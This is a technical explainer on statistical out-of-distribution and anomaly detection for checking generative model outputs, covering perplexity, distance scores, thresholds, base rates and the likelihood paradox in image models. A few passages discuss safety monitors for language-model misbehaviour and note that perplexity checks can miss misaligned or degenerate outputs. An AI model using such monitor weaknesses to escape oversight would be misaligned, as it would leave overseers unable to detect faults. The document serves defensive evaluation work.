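# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detection for checking generative model outputs

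## What it means to test outputs against a reference

Out-of-distribution detection and anomaly detection are statistical methods for finding data that differ from a sample accepted as normal. Banks use them to look for fraud, and network administrators use them to look for intruders. An evaluator can also use them to check the outputs of a generative model, a program that produces text, images or simulated measurements. The evaluator collects material known to be acceptable and measures how far new outputs differ from it. This doesn't require a correct answer for each output.

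One of the simplest checks of this sort is to look for characters that don't belong in an answer. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers that run its language model, Claude. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or word fragments) that should almost never appear in the context, so a reply to a question in English could have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Engineers rolled back the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to the deployment process.

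That test relies only on the fact that normal replies to English prompts rarely contain Thai script, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer to any question. It would therefore flag a reply to a request for a Thai translation and miss a false statement in flawless English.

### The nominal reference

The nominal reference is the sample or distribution that an evaluator accepts as normal. For an image generator, it is usually real data, such as photographs. In physics, it often comes from a simulator, a slow but trusted program that the generative model is meant to replace with something faster. With a simulator, the evaluator can produce more reference data whenever computing time allows.

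Language models seldom have an authoritative reference to be tested against. Evaluators can instead use an earlier version of the same model, which shows what has changed since, or a set of trusted examples. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations labelled safe. The reference can also be a record of a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, on examples the evaluator trusts.

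The choice of reference determines what counts as a departure. A test against an earlier version of a model counts improvements as departures along with faults, and it cannot detect a fault that both versions share. A test against real photographs counts a deliberately surreal picture as a departure even if the user asked for one.

### Unusual, different and bad

The literature uses "outlier", "anomaly" and "out-of-distribution" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond*, a 2022 survey, uses horses to illustrate the differences. If the reference is the distribution of horses, a Falabella, a very small breed, is an outlier because it is improbable but still a horse. A zebra comes from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*,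 noting that an outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution without any distribution shift.

For generated outputs, people usually care about a further property, which is whether the output is wrong or harmful. An output can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a reference might consist of a language model's ordinary answers, a few of which are in verse.

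- A correct answer in verse is an outlier. It comes from the reference distribution and there is nothing wrong with it.
- Suppose the company serving the model quietly replaces it with another one, which gives a correct answer in plain prose. That answer is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the reference, although nothing about it looks odd and it harms nobody.
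- A fluent answer with an arithmetic slip, of a kind the original model has always made at the same rate, is bad. It is neither an outlier nor out-of-distribution.

We can measure how far "unusual" and "bad" diverge for image classifiers, because every error can be counted. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) paired each of three reference image datasets with nine sets of foreign images: pictures of other classes, pictures they had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and pictures altered to fool the network. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every foreign image and accepts every reference image, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would stop. Eighteen scenarios should have been easy for the detector, because the foreign images belonged to classes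 the network had never learned and was bound to mislabel. The median share of errors stopped in these scenarios was still below 93%, because the network also mislabeled some reference images, which the detector accepted.

Detectors also commonly reject unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly. One network labelled 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and 80.4% after researchers doubled their brightness. A detector that rejected all the brightened photographs would have discarded about four correct labels for every wrong one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection in images from a landing aircraft, therefore treats monitoring for unfamiliar inputs and monitoring for model failures as separate tasks.

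### Scoring a single output

An anomaly score is a number that is higher when an output fits the reference less well. A count of Thai characters could serve as a crude score. More general scores use a neural network's probabilities or the values it computes internally.

The likelihood of an item is the probability, or probability density, that a model assigns to it. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the likelihood of the text. Since the product shrinks as a text grows, evaluators usually work with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

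$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $w_t$ is the token in position $t$. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. In a text of four tokens, changing one of those probabilities to 1 in 1,000 raises the perplexity to about 9.5. In a text of 100 tokens, the same change raises it only to 2.13, so a single bizarre word has little effect on the perplexity of a long answer.

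The score also depends on which copy of the model supplies the probabilities. Anthropic's misconfigured servers gave the stray characters a high probability, so a score computed from those same probabilities could easily have looked normal. A correctly configured copy would have given the characters a very low probability. A low likelihood is an imperfect sign even that an output is unusual, because nearly all samples from a distribution can fall in a region, the typical set, that does not contain its densest point.

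Likelihood is an even weaker sign of error. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, solve mathematics problems, of which it gets about a quarter right. They used the probability of the least probable token in each step of a solution as a warning signal. With false alarms limited to around 30% of correct solutions, this signal caught about half of the wrong ones. A separate model trained to grade reasoning steps caught more than 90% under the same limit. The main advantage of the generator's own probabilities is that they require no extra computation.

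The other family of scores measures distance. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents a text or an image, and activations can serve in the same way. Either turns an output into a point in a space, usually one of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the reference into a cloud of points. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance of a point from the mean of the cloud, scaled by how much the cloud varies in each direction:

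$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the new point, $\mu$ is the reference mean, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together.

Two coordinates are enough to see what the scaling does. Suppose the reference answers average 200 words and 10 sentences, with standard deviations of 50 words and 2.5 sentences, and a correlation of 0.8 between the two. One new answer has 300 words in 15 sentences. Another has 300 words in 5 sentences. Each lies exactly two standard deviations from the mean on both counts, so checking word count and sentence count separately cannot tell the answers apart. In standardized units $z_1$ and $z_2$ the squared distance is

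$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 2(0.8)\,z_1 z_2}{1 - 0.8^2}$$

The answer with 15 sentences has $z = (2, 2)$ and $d^2 = 1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$, so its distance is 2.1. The answer with 5 sentences has $z = (2, -2)$ and $d^2 = 14.4/0.36 = 40$, so its distance is 6.3. It is farther out because long answers normally have more sentences, and its 60-word sentences break that pattern. If the reference follows a two-dimensional bell curve, about 11% of its answers lie farther out than the answer with 15 sentences, and about two in a billion lie farther out than the one with 5.

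If a test measures only word count and sentence count, a false answer of 200 words in 10 sentences has a distance of zero from a reference point with the same counts. Distance can't reflect a property that the coordinates leave out, and it is hard to know what an embedding with thousands of coordinates leaves out.

### Setting the threshold

The evaluator flags an output when its score is above a threshold. Evaluators usually choose the threshold by scoring normal data that was not used to build the score, then picking a value that only a small share of the items exceed. Feng and colleagues choose 1%, so about 22 of their 2,160 held-out safe conversations score above the threshold. The data have to be held out because a score fitted to a sample tends to be lower on that sample than on new data of the same kind.

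The same procedure yields a p-value. The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that the new output follows the reference distribution, and the p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a version that needs only ranks. With $n$ held-out normal items, and with high scores meaning a poor fit,

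$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out items scoring at least as high as } x}{n+1}$$

If 4 of 999 held-out items score at least as high as the new output, then $p = 5/1000 = 0.005$, and an evaluator who flags everything at or below 0.01 will flag it. The p-values are valid for any score, but a poorly designed score won't make them small for the outputs that should be flagged. With $n$ held-out items, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so 100 items are too few for any threshold much stricter than 1%.

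The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that a detector flags. Calibration sets this rate only on average across possible held-out samples, so the true rate for an evaluator's one sample may be above or below the target. Following earlier work, Bates and colleagues show that for a target rate $\alpha$ and $n$ held-out items, the true rate has a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With a target of 10% and 100 held-out items, there is about a one-in-eighteen chance that the true rate exceeds 15%. With 1,600 items, it is very unlikely to exceed even 12%. Stricter targets are harder to meet. At a target of 1%, 1,600 items still leave roughly a 3% chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5%.

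The test also assumes that the held-out data contain only normal outputs. An evaluator might set the threshold so that 10 of 1,000 held-out items score above it. If those 10 are bad outputs that slipped in, almost no normal output will cross the threshold, but many bad ones will stay below it too. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination often makes the test too cautious in this way and less able to detect outliers. When the contaminating items score lower than normal ones, the false alarm rate can instead rise above the target.

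The other assumption is that normal outputs in use resemble the held-out ones. A threshold calibrated on English conversations may flag harmless conversations in Swahili more often than intended. Feng and colleagues include Swahili conversations in their benchmark to measure this kind of false alarm.

Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of bad outputs that a detector flags, but also produces more false positives. AUROC summarizes this tradeoff over all thresholds. It is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so random scoring gives 0.5. If four normal outputs score 1, 2, 3 and 5 and two anomalous ones score 4 and 6, the anomalous output scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.875.

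AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can make them look better than they are. Suppose the scores for normal and anomalous outputs follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The AUROC is 0.92, which sounds excellent, but recall is 37% at a 1% false positive rate and 14% at 0.1%.

### Testing a whole batch

Some faults become apparent only when many outputs are compared with a reference. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for specific verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. Because one "little goblin" in an answer can be harmless or even charming, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) observes, the change shows only in a comparison with the earlier rate.

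Suppose, using an invented starting rate, that the word appeared in 1% of the earlier model's answers and now appears in 2.75%. In 100 answers, the earlier model would be expected to use the word in one and the new model in about three, but the earlier model would reach three or more by chance about 8% of the time. In 10,000 answers, the expected count is 100, give or take 10, for the earlier model and about 275 for the new one. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation, even though each answer might pass inspection on its own. An image generator that returned the same perfect photograph every time would be a more extreme case of outputs that look fine individually but are abnormal as a group.

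A two-sample test formalizes this kind of comparison by testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that the outputs follow the reference distribution. The evaluator computes a test statistic, a single number that grows with the difference between the samples. A simple example is the gap in how often a word occurs. More general statistics include the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarities within and between the samples, and the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the reference and a fitted alternative explain the data.

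The evaluator recomputes the statistic on many fresh samples from the reference to find out how large it gets by chance. The p-value comes from the same ranking formula as before, applied to whole samples instead of single outputs.

Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when the distributions do differ, and it depends heavily on batch size. *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a generator trained on 500,000 points from a known four-dimensional distribution. Batches of its output were tested against 100,000 reference points, and the p-values were converted to Z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution's upper tail has a probability equal to the p-value. With 5,000 generated points, the median Z-score was 0.39, equivalent to a p-value of about 0.35 and no evidence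 of a fault. For the same generator, it was 1.93 with 10,000 points, 3.70 with 20,000, and 5.93 with 40,000, the last equivalent to a p-value of around one in a billion. A passed test therefore means little without the batch size and some idea of how large a discrepancy that batch could have exposed.

Cappelli and colleagues also tested real points against the generator as the reference, and the Z-score at 40,000 points fell to 4.05. They attribute the difference to the generator placing some probability where the true distribution has almost none. Generated points in those regions stand out against real data, but the reverse test has no real points there.

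Rejecting the null hypothesis does not identify which outputs are responsible. OpenAI got closer to the cause of ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins by grouping responses by personality setting. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Faulty outputs are harder to find when they are few and resemble normal ones. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, expect such cases to matter more as generative models improve, because the faults that are easy to separate will be eliminated first.

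### When bad outputs are rare

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad, and a detector has a recall of 50% at a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 500 of the bad outputs. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 good ones, which is 9,990. Of the 10,490 flags, 500 are right, or 4.8%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are bad, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right, known as precision, is

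$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same detector looks very different at other values of $\pi$:

| Share of outputs that are bad | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 8% | 81% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% |

The first row of the table applies to a test set with equal numbers of good and bad cases. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, notes that precision on such a set is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will face, and recalculates it for sets with 1%, 5% and 10% bad cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict another model's misbehaviour, assumes 8%, based on the rate of malicious user requests, the closest available stand-in for the rate of bad model behaviour. The table shows how much the results depend on such a guess.

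In the example with 1,000 bad outputs, raising recall helps less than lowering the false positive rate. If the detector caught every bad output at the same false positive rate, only 9% of its flags would be correct. If recall stayed at 50% and the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, 33% would be correct.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the base-rate argument for computer security alarms. In its example, a site logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector flags all 20, its false positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms are genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

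A flag can still be a useful reason to look more closely. Someone who reads only the 10,490 flagged outputs finds a bad one about every 21 items, compared with one in 1,000 before, but never sees the other 500 bad outputs. Running a second detector of the same quality on the flagged outputs would leave 250 true alarms and about 100 false ones if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. That assumption is optimistic if both respond to unusualness, because a harmless oddity that sets off one will often set off the other.

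## Image models that rate house numbers above their own training data

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that Glow, an image model, gave higher probability density to photographs of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. The training set was CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and the house numbers came from a dataset called SVHN. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image into random-looking numbers by reversible steps, which makes the density of any image computable. The result is a problem for anomaly detectors that flag low-density images, because they rely on images unlike the training data getting lower density.

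Their figures are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in an image (3,072, for 32 by 32 pixels in three colours). A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Images given to the CIFAR-10 model | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
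| A uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

House numbers score higher than the CIFAR-10 test images by an average of 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the density of a house number is therefore higher by a factor with nearly a thousand digits. A detector that flags low likelihood would discard CIFAR-10 images, such as horses and trucks, before the house numbers.

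The same ordering also appeared with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses and reconstructs images. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Models trained on clothing pictures (FashionMNIST) gave handwritten digits (MNIST) higher likelihoods than clothes, and a model trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) gave house numbers higher likelihoods than faces. But the effect did not occur in reverse, since a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers.

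Nalisnick and colleagues explained this asymmetry by variance. Near its centre, a model's log-density is roughly quadratic, like a hilltop. If two datasets have the same mean $x_0$, the difference in their average log-likelihood is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p]\approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

Here $p^*$ is the training distribution, $q$ is the other distribution, the $\Sigma$s are their covariance matrices, and $\nabla^2\log p$ is the curvature of the log-density at its peak. This curvature is negative, so data with a smaller variance stay closer to the peak and score higher. The variances, summed over the pixels of each colour channel, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10.

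For a restricted Glow that stretches every image by the same amount, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN than for the training data, whatever the model's parameters. It also implies that fading images toward grey should raise their likelihood, and fading did so for both datasets. The researchers admit that the approximation is crude, and their calculation for the restricted model does not directly apply to the ordinary Glow in the table.

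### Where samples fall

The CIFAR-10 model never generated anything that looked like a house number. This is possible because density is probability per unit of volume, and in thousands of dimensions a region of high density can have so little volume that samples never land there.

A Gaussian distribution shows how this happens. Let it have 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. At distance $r$ from the mean, the log-density is

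$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

which is highest at the mean. But $r^2$ is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Samples therefore lie about 55 units from the mean, nearly all of them between 53 and 58. The log-density at the mean is higher than theirs by about 3072/2 = 1,536 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm).

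The volume of a thin shell around the mean grows in proportion to $r^{3071}$. Moving from 27.7 units out to 55.4 lowers the log-density by 1,152 nats but multiplies the shell's volume by $2^{3071}$, a gain of 2,129 nats. The gain in volume outweighs the loss in density, so samples almost never fall near the mean. If the mean were a plain grey image, every sample would be grey with heavy static.

That shell is the Gaussian's typical set. A distribution's typical set contains the items whose negative log-density is close to the distribution's entropy, which is the average negative log-density.

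### The typicality test

If samples belong in the typical set, a likelihood that is too high is as suspicious as one that is too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test for a batch of $M$ images.

1. Estimate the model's entropy $\hat H$ by averaging $-\log p(x)$ over the training images. The model's own samples may seem the more natural choice, but they worked worse. With them, a Glow trained on clothing pictures failed to flag any batches of letters (NotMNIST), even at 25 images per batch.
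2. Compute how far the batch average is from that entropy, in either direction:

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|$$

3. Set the threshold by the bootstrap, which means resampling the data with replacement. The researchers drew 50 batches of size $M$ from 5,000 held-out reference images, computed $\hat\epsilon$ for each, and took the 99th percentile.
4. Flag the new batch if its $\hat\epsilon$ is above the threshold.

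With only 50 values, a 99th percentile is close to the largest of them, which may be part of why the false positive rate was sometimes above 1%. It never exceeded 5%. The share of foreign batches that the test flagged varied far more:

| Model and training data | Foreign images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
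| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, clothing | Digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, clothing | Digits | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE, clothing | Letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |

So the test detects the house numbers when it is given ten at once. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did about as well (44% at two images, 100% at ten), which suggests that the gain comes from checking for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, and has little to do with the bootstrap.

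The test works less well on single images than on batches. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues repeated it with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024). For house numbers, the AUROC was 0.86 with single images and 0.996 with batches of five. For celebrity faces, it was 0.37 with single images and 0.47 with batches, both worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

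Larger batches don't help when the typical set of the other distribution lies inside the model's own, a case in which Nalisnick and colleagues state that the test must fail. Other distributions can meet this condition easily, because the test reduces each image to one number. In the Gaussian example, a source that always puts 55.4 in one coordinate and 0 in all the rest produces output that looks nothing like a sample from the Gaussian. It still passes at any batch size, because it lies at the right distance from the mean.

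Real datasets come close to this. Under a Glow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces, and the CIFAR-10 images had an even smaller $\hat\epsilon$ than the held-out faces. The letters under PixelCNN are another such case. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories, even at 150 images per batch. The researchers attributed this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but that explanation would need CIFAR-100 to be a subset of CIFAR-10. A simpler explanation seems to be that both collections contain similar small photographs and so have similar likelihoods.

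### Entropy, or a badly learned density

Typicality explains how images can have a high likelihood and never come out of the generator. It doesn't explain why house numbers in particular end up with one. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point to the entropy of the incoming data. For data from any distribution $Q$, the average log-likelihood under a model $P_\theta$ is

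$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-\mathbb{H}(Q)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how badly the model fits $Q$. The second is the entropy of $Q$, which is low for simple, repetitive data. A low enough entropy can more than offset a bad fit.

Even a perfect model can assign a higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data than to typical data from its own distribution. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the model assigns heads exactly that probability. Sequences of 100 tosses of this coin have an average log-likelihood of −67.3. A two-headed coin always gives 100 heads, which has a log-likelihood of 100 log 0.6 = −51.1. The two-headed coin's sequence scores higher, although the 60% coin would produce it only about once in $10^{22}$ attempts.

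If entropy is the problem, one remedy is to subtract the log-likelihood under a second, more general model, because the entropy of the incoming data appears in both models' average log-likelihoods and cancels. Researchers had already had some success with such likelihood ratios, in one case using PNG compression in place of the second model.

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, instead blame the densities the networks learn. They argue that a dataset can have the same mean as another and a smaller variance without lying inside it. For example, a ball in the hole of a ring has the same centre as the ring and a smaller spread, but need not touch it. A plain Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, fitted to CIFAR-10, gave house numbers a far lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 test images, separating the two with an AUROC of 1.0. With clothing as the reference data and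 digits as the out-of-distribution data, the Gaussian reached 0.87, while a flow model with 44 million parameters scored 0.5, no better than chance.

These two accounts are compatible because the entropies depend only on the datasets, while the KL term also depends on the model. The KL term outweighed the difference in entropy for the Gaussian, which gave house numbers very little density, but not for Glow. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that a poor fit may be part of the cause, since a perfect model of animal photographs would give images of house numbers no density if the two never overlap.

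A model that fits the reference data better does not necessarily detect foreign data better. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example in which the reference data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the foreign data follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The exact model of the reference gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model wrongly centred on −2 gives 0.921, because it no longer assigns low likelihood to reference points far to the left. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports a similar result for real networks, with partly trained flows mostly detecting foreign images better than fully trained ones.

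Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Dauncey and colleagues converted the colours of 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value (brightness). The images were the same, but their likelihoods shifted by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, compared with a gap of only 1.075 between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers.

### Diffusion models and later evidence

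Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Dauncey and colleagues found that these models behave the same way. They trained diffusion models on each of four image datasets, and the choice of training set had surprisingly little effect on how the models ranked the four by likelihood. Because a full calculation takes 1,000 steps per image, they used only the likelihood of the final denoising step, which left some doubt about the result. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) largely removed that doubt in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They computed a likelihood for the whole process, and a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 still gave SVHN images higher likelihoods.

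Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered the sampling process toward the highest-density images and got blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never returned images with likelihoods that high. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small the file became under compression. But they had deliberately blurred six in seven of those images, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

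In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) added slight random noise to images of house numbers before giving them to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC for this pair can be below 0.1 without noise, but it rose almost to 1 with enough noise. This method requires knowing which images are foreign, so it can't be used as a detector. They then built a detector that uses a separate network to measure how closely each image resembles the reference data, and adds more noise to images that resemble it less. It worked about as well when the flow received only the noise and no image, so the flow was in effect measuring the amount of noise while the separate network identified the foreign images.

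It is now fairly clear that newer models show the reversal too, and that likelihood computed from pixels mainly tracks how much detail an image contains. It is less clear how much of the reversal is due to entropy and how much to a badly learned density. Adding noise does not separate the two causes, because it changes both the entropy and the fit.

One promising response is to model the density of embeddings instead of pixels. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that flagging low-density inputs is the best possible rule if out-of-distribution data are spread evenly over the space, and suggest that embeddings may suit this assumption better than pixels. Their diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 embeddings detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.869, but the one trained on CIFAR-100 embeddings detected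 CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of only 0.731.

Detection performance seems to depend mostly on the encoder, the network that produces the embedding. With ImageNet photographs as the reference, Ding and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.93 with the encoder DINOv2 and 0.64 with another, MAE. A simple nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.93 and 0.67 with the same two encoders. Distances between embeddings also fail in some cases.

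### Perplexity and repetitive text

Perplexity is a rescaled likelihood, so a rule that flags only high-perplexity text also misses anomalies that the model assigns a high likelihood. One example is a loop that repeats the same words, which is the text equivalent of a plain grey image.

Unlike the image models, language models do produce such outputs. A program that always picked the likelier side of the 60% coin would print 100 heads, and settings that make a language model favour its most probable tokens similarly push it towards repetition. Each repetition of a phrase also raises the probability of the next one, as *DharmaOCR* (2026) explains, citing earlier work. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs from models prompted without a topic, with rates of 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. Repetitive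 loops are less common in deployed products, but *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents one from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the coding tool Cursor.

*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) shows that different faults move perplexity in opposite directions. The researchers had GPT-4o write deliberately bad answers and measured their perplexity with another model, Falcon3-10B. Mean perplexity was 1.25 for repetitive answers and 13.24 for incoherent ones, with normal answers in between.

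A check based on the typicality test would flag answers with unusually low perplexity as well as those with unusually high perplexity. It would catch an answer with a perplexity of 1.25, but not every answer that repeats itself. Perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so a repetitive passage with low perplexity can offset an incoherent one with high perplexity. If an answer were half incoherent and half repetitive, with each half at the mean given above for its type, its overall perplexity would be about 4.1.

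A loop of repeated words can also have ordinary perplexity on its own. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) altered a Qwen model's activations to make its writing more formal, and discarded outputs whose perplexity was more than ten times normal. One setting produced text that began "The singular and singularly singular singular" and continued similarly. Its perplexity was 1.15 times normal, so a rule that also flagged low values would have missed it too. Scoring the text with a second model did not single it out either. The same problem affects the use of perplexity to look for misaligned behaviour.

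A direct measure of repetition is a cheap addition. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) reports perplexity alongside a count of repeated phrases and the token entropy, which is

$$H=-\sum_v \hat p_v\log_2 \hat p_v$$

where $\hat p_v$ is the share of the text's tokens that are token $v$. A text that cycles through four tokens has a token entropy of 2 bits, however long it is and whatever its perplexity. One in which 256 tokens occur equally often has 8 bits. Token entropy ignores word order, so shuffling a good answer into nonsense leaves it unchanged, but the shuffled text will normally have a much higher perplexity.

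## ImageNet experiments on what feature distance and uncertainty miss

Many detectors use a classifier, a network trained to sort items into known classes, instead of likelihood. A classifier turns an image into a list of features (the activations just before its output layer), then turns the features into one score per class, called a logit. Detectors can compute an anomaly score from either the features or the logits. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether an image came from a different distribution, and that adjusting the scoring formula won't fix this.

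1. A classifier learns whatever helps it tell the reference classes apart. Its training gives it no reason to represent how those classes differ from everything else.
2. Feature methods, such as Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an item's features are from those of reference items. A foreign item can land among the reference items if it differs from them only in ways the classifier never learned to represent.
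3. Uncertainty methods measure how much the classifier hesitates between the labels it knows. It may hesitate over a normal photograph that shows two objects, and it may confidently mislabel a foreign object.

If the premises hold, some errors will remain however precisely a detector measures distance or hesitation.

A small experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates the second premise. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) until it was 95% accurate, then used the Mahalanobis distance of its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks don't need to separate cats from dogs. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves an extreme version of this, which real networks don't reach: if all the training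 data come from one domain, a classifier that keeps only the information it needs for its labels keeps nothing about the domain.

### Missing information and unknown directions

The larger experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the reference. The foreign images came from ImageNet-OOD (photographs of objects outside those categories), Textures (close-ups of surfaces) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each of four networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both normal and foreign images with their correct labels. This information is never available to a real detector. The oracle still could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder foreign sets. The researchers call the gap between its AUROC and 1 irreducible error.

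This error is irreducible only for a given network. If normal and foreign images have the same distribution of features, no detector that reads those features can do better than chance, but another network might represent the difference. The oracle is also linear, so it only approximates the best possible detector. If the foreign images formed a ring around the normal ones, a linear classifier would fail and Mahalanobis distance would work well.

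A second kind of error arises when the features do contain the difference but the detector has no way to find it. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, the best score for telling two distributions apart is the ratio of their densities:

$$s^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{id}}$ is the density of the reference and $p_{\text{ood}}$ that of the anomalies. Reference data can only tell us about the denominator.

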